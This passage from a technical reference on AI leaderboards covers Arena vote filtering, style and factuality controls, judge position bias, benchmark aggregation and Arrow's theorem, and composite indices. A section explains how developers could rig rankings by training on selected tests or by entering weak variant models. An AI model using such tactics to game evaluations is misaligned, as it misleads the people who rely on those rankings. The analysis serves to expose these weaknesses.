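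A filter's effect on a model's rating depends on the share of votes it removes and on how much the model's win rate in those votes differs from its win rate in the rest. If a filter removes 10% of votes, and a model won 60% of those and 50% of the rest, the model's overall win rate falls from 51% to 50%. That lowers its rating by about 7 points, which equals the leader's margin in November 2026. If the filter removes only 4% of votes, the same difference in win rates lowers the rating by about 3 points. These examples remove whole groups of votes. A few votes chosen for maximum damage can have a far larger effect than their number suggests.

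Removing anomalous voters is meant to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. Whether it does depends on the test for "anomalous", which Arena's announcement did not describe. A test based on disagreement with the majority could remove both people who click at random and experts whose votes reflect unusual standards rather than errors.

Arena restarted Claude Fable 5's scores on the boards for code, images, documents and search. The model had joined those boards in June, so Arena dropped two to three weeks of votes. Arena gave no reason in its entry. If the system behind the name had changed, the restart corrected an error, as LMSYS did when it separated the two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. A date cut-off without a stated reason is harder to judge, because it also replaces one sample of voters and prompts with another.

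In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of direct chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to a model of their choice, into battles between two randomly chosen models. This was the largest change to the supply of votes. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them are about coding. Arena drops the battle if the visitor skips the vote, so these battles produce no ties.

That last detail interacts with the tie rule. Suppose a model wins 60% of its decisive battles. If 35% of its battles are ties, each counted as half a win, its average score is 56.5%, which puts it 45 points above its opponents. With no ties, its score is 60% and its lead is 70 points. A strong model that joined after May 2026 probably has a larger share of votes without ties than an older one, and would gain points from that difference even if voters liked both equally. Arena's two corrections for direct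 chats don't address this effect.

Those corrections, for the answer on the left and for models from the developer whose model wrote the earlier turns, each add a fixed amount to one side's log-odds. The position term corrects a plain error, since an answer's position does not affect its quality. The developer term is less clear-cut because it removes two effects. Voters may favour a familiar style only because it continues the conversation smoothly, which would give an unearned advantage to a company with many direct chats. But people also choose which model to chat with, and someone who picked an Anthropic model may really prefer how Anthropic's models write.

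### Machine judges that favour a position

Position also distorts rankings that rely on AI judges, even when every judge sees every pair in both orders. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Several recent methods estimate each judge's sensitivity, or how strongly its choices follow differences in quality, as am-ELO does for human voters. The builder may then drop a judge with low sensitivity as unreliable.

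Averaging a judge's votes over both orders of a pair removes the advantage of coming first, but it can also make the judge look much less sensitive to differences in quality. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. In another pair, one answer is better, and without position bias the judge would pick it 73% of the time. With the bias, the judge picks it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 60%. The log-odds of picking the better answer fall from 1 to 0.39.

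If $D$ is the chance that the judge picks the first of two equal answers minus the chance that it picks the second, the fitted sensitivity near equal quality is about

$$\gamma\,(1 - D^2)$$

where $\gamma$ is the true sensitivity. For the 90% judge, $D$ is 0.8 and the fit finds only 36% of the true value. The remedy is a position term for each judge. In full, OSCAR gives judge $k$ log-odds of

$$\gamma_k(s_A - s_B) + \beta_k^{\text{position}} + \beta_k^{\text{length}} L + \beta_k^{\text{family}} F$$

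for preferring the answer in the first slot. Here $s$ is a model's strength, $L$ compares the lengths of the answers, and $F$ marks whether one of them comes from the judge's own model family. The family term has a real bias to absorb: in September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

The researchers tested OSCAR on 65,208 judgments from four datasets. In one dataset, they estimated each judge's position bias on some questions and its sensitivity on others. For 15 judges with usable estimates, the formula's predictions of lost sensitivity had a correlation of 0.99 with the estimates on a log scale. Adding a position term cut the prediction error on held-out judgments by 14% to 23%. It also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity on three of the four datasets.

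On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, adding a position term to the fit also moved GPT-4 ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1 into first place among six models. The whole order then matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, but only two neighbouring models swapped places. The gains were larger in simulations, where OSCAR found the best of eight models in 96 of 100 runs, against 12 for a fit that corrected only for length. However, the simulated judges had exactly the kinds of bias that OSCAR models, so real gains are likely to be smaller.

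A low sensitivity can also be genuine. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, and its sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even after the correction. A strong position bias makes even a sensitive judge's votes less informative, because position decides most of them. For the 90% judge, a vote between two close models carries about 36% as much information as an unbiased judge's vote. The builder should therefore record which answer came first and include the position term before deciding which judges to drop.

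If all the judges and models come from the same two families, a fit with the family term cannot separate a judge's bias toward its own family from a real difference in quality. Two equal models with neutral judges would produce the same votes as two unequal models with judges whose family biases exactly cancel the difference. Adding a judge from a third family solves the problem, provided it compares models from one of the original families with models from the other.

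### Style control

The same technique becomes more debatable when the extra term describes the answer itself. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the fit: length, headings, bold text and lists. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s, \qquad z_s = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{s,A} - f_{s,B}}{f_{s,A} + f_{s,B}}\right)$$

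where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $f_s$ is the amount of feature $s$ in each answer and $\gamma_s$ is its effect on votes. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but negligible between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are in standard deviations, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation gains 43 rating points, enough to turn an even battle into a 56% win chance. These were some of the changes in overall rank:

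| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th, 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features the fit included, and neither the votes nor the word "style" determines which features to include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

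The change is still visible in Arena's current lists. GPT-4o-mini leads Claude 3 Opus by 1286 to 1262 in the October 2026 list, which Arena publishes without style control, but Claude 3 Opus leads by 1322 to 1318 in the standard list from November. The two old models can be identified by their developer and price. Neither gained a vote in the three weeks between the lists, so style control is the likely cause of nearly all of the 28-point swing. Only GPT-4o-mini's lead is larger than the margin of error.

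Each model has its own strength in the fit, so the length coefficient comes from how votes change when the same models write longer or shorter answers. This is better than penalising models for being wordy on average, but it does not separate padding from useful detail. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out its steps is both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the effect of quality. For this reason, LMSYS called its analysis observational and planned randomised trials.

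Even with a perfect estimate, the choice between a ranking with style control and one without it depends on how the answers will be used. A company that shows customers the raw answers needs the ranking without style control, which predicts which answer people will prefer as the models wrote it. A company that will rewrite every answer into its own template needs the ranking with style control, which predicts which answer people would prefer if both had the same length and formatting.

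Style control is now standard on the text ranking. The tracking site LLM Reference lists the style-controlled version from 28 October 2026 as the default view. On the search ranking, Arena made the version without style control the default in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

### The factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena added an optional setting that tackles one of the worries behind style control directly. Voters may reward a polished answer without noticing that it is wrong, so Arena checks the claims in a random sample of battles. Software extracts each claim that could be verified on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a second, factual battle, by a margin that depends on the gap. The fit then finds one set of ratings that minimises

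$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small penalty on extreme ratings. Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the weight $w$ is 25%.

By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In text battles, 87% of the claims were true. As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's leading models gain points or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's lose points or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily. Factuality and human preference scores were only weakly related, so the weight strongly affects the order.

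For small gaps, the combined gap between two models is roughly the weighted average of their gaps on votes and on facts. If one model leads another by 20 points on votes and trails by 60 on facts, they tie when facts get 25% of the weight. At 20% the popular model leads by 4 points, and at 30% it trails by 4. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that 25% is enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high while respecting the nuances of human preference. Many other weights could also meet that goal.

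Arena also scales the factual margins to vary as much as human votes do, which affects how far apart the models are on facts before it applies the weight. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the factual battle is a tie when those claims are true on the whole, and that answer loses when they are false. If neither answer makes any, the battle has no factual result. A model therefore never loses a factual battle by avoiding checkable claims, and only the human votes count against empty answers. Arena describes the checking as very pedantic and notes that a helpful answer that is 90% true may be worth more than a short one that is entirely true. Many users would choose the short one for medical or legal questions.

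## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Arena's factuality setting combines two signals with a single weight. A general index of capability may combine ten or forty benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring. The index's builder has to turn each model's scores into one number, and the choice among common methods can change which model ranks first.

### The formulas

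When $M$ models each take $T$ tests and model $i$ scores $s_{it}$ on test $t$, the simplest index is the mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{it}$. A weighted mean is $\sum_t w_t s_{it}$, where the builder chooses weights $w_t$ that add up to 1.

Both treat a point on one test as worth the same as a point on any other. If scores run from 20 to 80 on one test and from 88 to 92 on another, the second test has almost no effect on the order even when the weights are equal. To correct this, some builders rescale each test before averaging, for example with

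$$\tilde{s}_{it} = \frac{s_{it} - \min_j s_{jt}}{\max_j s_{jt} - \min_j s_{jt}}$$

The best model on each test now gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A common alternative is to subtract the test's mean score from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

When the raw results are errors, builders often divide them by the errors of a baseline model. If they then take the arithmetic mean, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 4 on two tests, and model B has errors of 2 and 2. With A as the baseline, B's relative errors are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse. With B as the baseline, A's relative errors are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% worse. The geometric mean (multiply the $T$ ratios and take the $T$-th root) is 1 in both cases. Changing the baseline multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor,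 so it can't change the order.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to compare 21 models that forecast series such as electricity demand and shop sales. Its skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of a model's relative errors over 100 tasks. It clips each relative error to between 0.01 and 100 so that one very bad forecast can't dominate the score.

Other methods ignore the size of the scores and use only their order on each test. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tests:

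$$W_i = \frac{1}{T(M-1)} \sum_t \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_{it} > s_{jt}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{it} = s_{jt}] \right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Average rank is the mean of a model's places on the tests. It orders the models the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards $M-1$ points for first place, $M-2$ for second and so on.

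Shchur and colleagues prove that win rate and average rank always agree. Suppose that on one test $a$ models finish ahead of model $i$ and $e$ models tie with it. If tied models share the average of their places, model $i$'s rank is $r = 1 + a + e/2$. It beats the other $M-1-a-e$ models and gets half a win for each tie, so its win rate on that test is

$$\frac{M-1-a-e/2}{M-1} = 1 - \frac{r-1}{M-1}$$

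Averaging over tests gives $W_i = 1 - (\bar{r}_i - 1)/(M-1)$, where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rank. $M$ is the same for every model, so a better average rank always means a higher win rate.

The Bradley-Terry method also gives the same order if every model takes every test, each test counts equally and ties count as half a win. Each pair of models is then compared the same number of times, once per test. As in a fit to votes, each model's predicted wins must equal its real wins. If one model has a higher rating than another, it has a higher predicted chance of beating any third model, and it is also favored when the two are compared directly. Its total of predicted wins is therefore higher, and so is its total of real wins. This argument fails when some models skip tests, because some pairs are then compared more often than others.

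The choice between errors and ranks changes the order of models in the forecasting results. By win rate, FlowState (73.3%) is fourth, Toto-1.0 (72.4%) fifth and TabPFN-TS (69.7%) sixth. By skill score, TabPFN-TS (41.5%) is fourth, Toto-1.0 (40.8%) fifth and FlowState (39.9%) sixth. A statistical method called AutoETS has a win rate of 33.0%, well above the baseline's 19.6%, but a skill score of −26.8%, because it often beats the baseline but occasionally fails badly. A user who can check each forecast before relying on it might accept this, but AutoETS is a poor choice for an unattended system.

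### When scores are missing

Averaging only the available scores inflates the results of models that skipped hard tests, as the Epoch AI example at the start of this reference showed. The builder can instead drop models with missing scores, drop tests with missing scores, or fill in the missing scores. Dropping tests is a problem in a ranking that keeps adding models, because whenever a new model lacks a score on a test, that test has to be removed for every model.

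Shchur and colleagues substitute another model's score in two cases. If a forecasting model crashes or runs out of time, it gets the score of a simple baseline that repeats last season's values. If a model's developer reports having trained on a task's data, the model gets the score of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model at the benchmark's release that had seen none of the data. This removes the advantage of having seen the data without disqualifying the model. Honest reporting lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's, which may even rise. The policy did not affect the order here, since the remaining models kept their places when the researchers left out a model that had seen 28 tasks and removed the 10 tasks that at least one other model had seen.

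They also tested different task weights. Their benchmark has many tasks from energy and retail and few from transport and nature. Giving each subject area or each data frequency the same total weight barely changed the win-rate order, although a few neighbouring models swapped places. For example, when each frequency had equal weight, the win rate of an ensemble of statistical methods rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, passing a neural network whose win rate fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

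### Two extra models reverse the order

Suppose model P scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tests, and model Q scores 65, 62 and 62. P ranks first by mean score, 70 to 63, but Q ranks first by win rate because it scores higher on two of the three tests.

Now two weaker models join the comparison. R scores 80, 55 and 55, and S scores 75, 54 and 54. P's win rate becomes $(1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3})/3 = 0.78$, and Q's becomes $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. P overtakes Q, although neither model's scores have changed. On the first test, R and S rank between P and Q, which widens P's lead from one place to three. On the other two tests, R and S rank below both P and Q, so Q's lead remains one place.

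| Method | P and Q alone | After R and S join |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | P 70, Q 63 | P 70, Q 63 |
| Geometric mean | P 68.7, Q 63.0 | P 68.7, Q 63.0 |
| Median | Q 62, P 60 | Q 62, P 60 |
| Mean after rescaling to 0–1 | Q 0.67, P 0.33 | P 0.83, Q 0.67 |
| Mean win rate | Q 0.67, P 0.33 | P 0.78, Q 0.67 |
| Average rank | Q 1.33, P 1.67 | P 1.67, Q 2.00 |
| Tests won, head to head | Q 2, P 1 | Q 2, P 1 |

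The ranking by rescaled mean also flips, because the best and worst models in the pool set the ends of each scale. A builder can avoid this by fixing those ends in advance, for instance at the scores of random guessing and a human expert. The Bradley-Terry ranking flips too, since it matches the ranking by win rate when all models take the same tests. With only P and Q in the pool, it puts Q 120 points ahead.

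The plain mean gives a stable order, but that order depends on the weight of the first test. P leads as long as that test has more than about 7.4% of the weight, however the rest is split between the other two. The margin is this wide because P wins the first test by 25 points and loses each of the others by only 2. The scores alone can't show whether 25 points on the first test really outweigh Q's two wins, because that depends on the tests themselves.

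### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The trouble with P and Q is an instance of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Take a fixed set of at least three models and a fixed number of tests, at least two. A rule receives one ranking of the models from each test and returns an overall ranking. The overall ranking must place every pair of models, possibly level, and must be transitive. The rule must also work for every possible combination of rankings from the tests. Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

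- **Weak Pareto:** if every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B, and never on where other models stand.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single test decides every pair, in the sense that whenever it ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too, whatever the other tests show.

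Mean win rate fails the second condition. Arrow's setting has a fixed set of models, so instead of adding models, suppose all four stay and the first-test scores of R and S drop to 50, below Q's. Q's win rate is then 0.89 and P's is 0.78. Their overall order has changed, even though every test still orders P and Q as before.

A majority vote among the tests on each pair of models satisfies the second condition but can fail transitivity. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found an example in HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model evaluations. They counted accuracy, speed and answer length on a set of logic questions as one vote each. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

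The theorem does not cover the mean of raw scores, because the mean uses the size of each gap as well as its direction. P's mean depends only on P's scores, so no third model can affect its order with Q. The mean also respects unanimity and has no dictator. But combining gaps from different tests this way assumes that a point has the same value on every test. If that assumption is false, avoiding the theorem helps little, since a test with a very wide spread of scores can determine the order of nearly every pair of models.

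Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each test's scale is arbitrary, meaning that stretching or shifting the scores on any one test must not change the overall order. This is why rescaling by the pool's best and worst scores did not help with P and Q. It removed the arbitrary units but made the order depend on R and S. The geometric mean avoids the impossibility with a weaker assumption, that multiplying any test's scores by a constant must not change the order, but it needs a true zero on every test.

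The theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real tests tend to agree on a lot. It therefore also does not imply that a given collection of tests will produce flips.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Their diversity score is 0 when all tests rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings look random. Their sensitivity score is the largest reordering they could produce with changes that should not matter. They added weaker models when the ranking used win rates. When it used mean scores, they replaced some of a test's answer labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test without favouring any of them.

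In the example of P and Q, replacing more than 84% of the labels on the first test would shrink P's 25-point win there to less than 4 points, the total of Q's two wins, and give Q the higher mean. Label noise therefore acts like lowering a test's weight, so the label-noise experiment essentially tests how much the weights matter.

Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that average ranks, the more diverse collections of tests were more sensitive. None had a better combination of diversity and stability than the straight line between a collection that repeats one test (no diversity, perfect stability) and one with random rankings. The researchers searched for the most damaging changes, so these results don't measure how much published rankings usually shift. The trade-off is still hard to avoid. If all tests agree, weights and extra models don't affect the ranking, but there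 is little reason to run more than one test.

In the later paper *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues prove that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the measurements' rankings have certain structures. One such structure is single-peakedness, which means the models can be placed in a line so that each measurement ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and measurements in HELM's version of the knowledge test MMLU, and 1,426 were single-peaked on all 57 subjects.

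In the same study, the researchers searched among measurements of accuracy and efficiency and found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model could change the order of others by average rank. On world history, for example, adding Llama-2 to 15 other models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. More accurate models are often slower, so a collection of accuracy tests alone would probably show fewer such cases.

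### How many tests a developer would have to train on

The aggregation method also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, May 2026) examines how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data for the model to rank first. It assumes that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100% and changes nothing else.

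If the combined score is a mean, a model that trails the leader by $\Delta$ points on average over $T$ tests has to gain $T\Delta$ points in total to catch up. The developer can do this on the fewest tests by picking those with the most room for improvement. A model that scores 60% on each of 57 subjects and trails by 10 points needs 570 points. Each subject offers at most 40, so perfect scores on 15 of them are enough.

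The researchers did the calculation for every model in two collections. These are the median numbers of tests:

| Method | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority on each pair | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Win rate is harder to cheat in this way because a perfect score on a test earns no more than a narrow win, so the model has to come first on almost every test. Under majority voting, a developer never needs to win much more than half the tests against any one rival, and the medians in the table are exactly half the tests, rounded up.

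However, the typical model in these collections is far from the top, and a developer has most to gain from cheating with a model that is already close. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would bring 0.98% of models to the top by mean, 0.49% by win rate and 0.33% by majority, so win rate is no longer the safest method by this measure. Finding the smallest set of tests a model would need to train on to reach the top under win rate is a hard problem in theory, but the researchers solved it exactly for both collections with standard software, so a developer could too.

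The study also leaves out a form of cheating that needs no training. P gained first place by win rate only because R and S entered. A developer in P's position could submit two weak variants of its own model, designed to score below that model but above its rival on the tests the model wins. These entries would not change either model's mean score. A public ranking that accepts any entry and uses win rates should therefore compute them against a fixed set of reference models.

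HELM has used both methods. It began with mean win rate because its tests used different kinds of score, which are awkward to average. Its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and magnify tiny differences. For a fixed use with known proportions of tasks, such as a support desk, a mean weighted by those proportions is the natural choice if the scores are in comparable units. Win rate suits a broad collection of tests with incompatible units, and the mean is worth publishing beside it where one exists.

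### A fitted scale for all tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another approach to gaps and units. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The software finds the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

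Missing scores need no special treatment because the fit uses only the available scores. Suppose two benchmarks have slope 1 and difficulties of 1 and 3. A model of capability 2 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If one such model has a score only on the easier benchmark and another only on the harder one, their averages differ by 46 points, but the fit gives them the same capability. The 2025 data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. Ho and colleagues drop models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and report that varying this rule changed little.

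Like vote-based ratings, the fit has arbitrary settings. Every capability and difficulty starts at 0 and every slope at 1, and a squared penalty of strength 0.1 restrains extreme values. Adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying all slopes by a constant and dividing all capabilities and difficulties by it. If that multiplier is negative, the whole ranking reverses, the same ambiguity that am-ELO had with its voters. Ho and colleagues remove these ambiguities by fixing the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 1 and its difficulty at 0. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

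The fit implicitly weights the benchmarks. A score $s$ is most informative about capability where the curve is steep, and in a least-squares fit its influence is proportional to $(\alpha_b\, s(1-s))^2$. A benchmark on which a model scores 50% therefore has about 28 times the influence of one with the same $\alpha_b$ on which it scores 95%. Benchmarks automatically lose influence as they saturate, so the order of the best models depends on a few hard, recent benchmarks, which have the fewest scores. Ho and colleagues think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

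Because the fit minimises squared errors, it ranks P above Q, as the mean does. If slopes must be positive and we ignore the penalty, ranking P higher means missing Q's small wins, which produces four errors of 1 point each, or 4 in total after squaring. Ranking Q higher means missing P's large win, which produces two errors of 12.5 points each, or 312.5 in total after squaring. New models can still affect the order of two old ones, because they change the estimates of the slopes and difficulties.

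The larger assumption is that one number describes a model. This is a decent approximation: on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explains 81% of the variation on average. However, the errors differ between model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a Claude and a Gemini model are close on the index, adding a few coding or image benchmarks could decide which ranks higher.

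Other data give broadly the same order. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler version, with a difficulty for each task and no slopes, to a separate collection of agent results, and its ranking of 74 models aligns with Epoch's. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with one built from different benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.97 over 118 model versions. With that many models, a correlation of 0.97 still allows a typical difference of about eight places. The correlation is high mainly because the list spans years of progress, and all the benchmarks rank recent models above old ones.

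### A revision that changed the gap: the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis is a weighted mean, and the firm revises it often. Its methodology page, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 14 legacy tests, including such former standards as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October 2026 with these weights:

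| Category | Tests and weights | Status in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | All kept |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | First new, second kept |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | First new, second upgraded |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Both upgraded |

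The index no longer includes GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train on, now make up 60% of its weight.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. A month earlier, under version 4.3, Opus 5.5 also had 58, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second with 56. GPT-6.1 Sol was then one point below GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' September 2026 article on GPT-6.1 Sol. In version 5, Sonnet 5.5 ranks below both OpenAI models. The two scores of 58 are not comparable because they come from different tests. The firm launched a separate Progress Index on the same day as version 5 to track trends over time.

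The change was much larger for open-weights models, whose files anyone can download. The best of them trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5. The 12-point gap is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but whose weights were not yet public. The best models with released weights scored 32. A reader who saw only the two gaps might conclude that open models had fallen far behind within weeks.

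Four tests that are new or upgraded in version 5 account for at least 11 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Kimi trails by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond, 16 on CritPt and at least 18 on FrontierCode. Multiplied by the tests' weights, these gaps come to 3.8, 3.1, 1.6 and at least 2.7 points. The two models are nearly level on the other half of the index, and Kimi leads every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Most of the increase in the gap from 3 points to 12 therefore comes from the revision, not from a change in the models. The new figure isn't necessarily wrong, since harder tests can reveal a difference that easier ones hid. Whether 3 or 12 describes the gap better depends on whether a buyer's work is more like research science or office tasks.

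The top two places also depend on the weights. GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 5.5 by 4 and 11 points on the two science tests (the 11-point lead is for Astra at its high effort setting), but Opus 5.5 makes up the difference on other tests. With the rounded scores that Artificial Analysis published, the two would tie if science counted for about 35% of the index instead of 25%. Weighting the four categories equally is a defensible convention, but there is no evidence that 25% is better than 35%. The effort setting matters even more. Opus 5.5 scores 35 points at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

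Of the nine tests, Opus 5.5 leads on three, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each. Zhang and Hardt found that diverse collections like this one are sensitive, so anyone choosing between the leaders should look at the separate scores first.

### Agent Arena's average of signals

Arena's ranking of AI agents combines signals from real work sessions instead of test scores. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, ranks the models separately on each signal, and averages the rankings. At its launch in June 2026, the ranking used five signals: whether users marked a task as a success, whether they praised more than they complained, how well the agent acted on corrections, how fast it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it called tools that do not exist.

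Even with equal weights, the score depends on how Arena divides up the signals. Two of the five measure users' approval, so approval gets 40% of the weight. It would get 25% if Arena merged those two into one signal. The spread of each signal also matters, as it does for a mean of test scores. If agents differ by 10 percentage points in success but only half a point in imaginary tools, the second signal will rarely affect the order.

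For each signal, an agent's score is its effect relative to a baseline:

$$\tau_a = \mathbb{E}[Y(a)] - \sum_b q_b\,\mathbb{E}[Y(b)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]$ is the average outcome when model $a$ runs the session, and $q_b$ is the weight of model $b$ in the baseline. The weights are usually equal. A model that succeeds in 70% of tasks, in a pool that averages 60%, has an effect of +10 points. If enough weak models join to lower the average to 50%, its effect rises to +20 points even though the model hasn't changed.

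Changing the pool of models can't reverse the order of two models, as it can with a win rate. Every model is measured against the same baseline, so a new entrant shifts all the effects on a signal by the same amount, and every model's average shifts equally. These shifts do make scores from different months hard to compare. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, which keeps the ranking current as tasks and users change but means that a model's score can drift for reasons unrelated to the model.

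Changes to the signals themselves do affect the order. Arena rewrote its steerability signal on 30 September and replaced its Bash Recovery signal with Bash Reliability on 12 October. (Bash is a common command-line language.) The old signal counted how many turns an agent needed to recover after an error. It ignored sessions without errors and counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. The new signal counts failures per command, so sessions without errors now help an agent's score.

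Suppose one agent fails on 10% of its commands and always recovers in one turn, while another fails on 1% and needs three turns. The first ranks higher under the old definition and the second under the new one. Arena reported that many models had shifted. It also replaced its fixed rules for detecting failures, which sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches, with an AI judge that considers each command's purpose. Arena made both changes at once, so readers can't tell from the published ranking how much each contributed.

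Both redefinitions make the signals match their names more closely, and Arena said it would publish recalculated past scores for each. On 18 November it updated the agent signals and definitions again and introduced an Agent Arena Index. A customer who followed one agent's score through that autumn would need the recalculated scores to distinguish an improvement in the agent from a change in the definitions.

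## Deciding which model is safest

Safety rankings use the same formulas as capability rankings, but their order depends more on the builder's choices. The failures that matter most are rare, so even a large test may contain only one or two. Failures also differ in how much harm they do, and running more trials can't settle how many leaked home addresses are as bad as one usable recipe for a nerve agent. A model can also look perfectly safe by refusing every request.

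### No failures in 500 trials, or one in 5,000

Suppose model A has no failures in 500 trials and model B has one failure in 5,000 trials of the same difficulty. A has the lower raw failure rate, 0% against 0.02%, but 500 clean trials are weak evidence that a model fails less than once in 5,000 trials.

One remedy is a prior on the failure rate, which works like the priors on ratings. A common neutral choice is the Jeffreys prior, whose results are the same whether the analyst works with failure rates or log-odds. It has the effect of adding half a failure and half a success to each record, so after $f$ failures in $n$ trials the estimated rate is

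$$\hat{p} = \frac{f + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

Another remedy is to compare upper bounds on the models' failure rates. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. For a model with no failures in $n$ trials, the bound $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so it is roughly $3/n$.

| Measure | A: 0 in 500 | B: 1 in 5,000 | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0% | 0.020% | A |
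| 0.1 failures and 0.1 successes added | 0.020% | 0.022% | A |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.10% | 0.03% | B |
| One failure and one success added | 0.20% | 0.04% | B |
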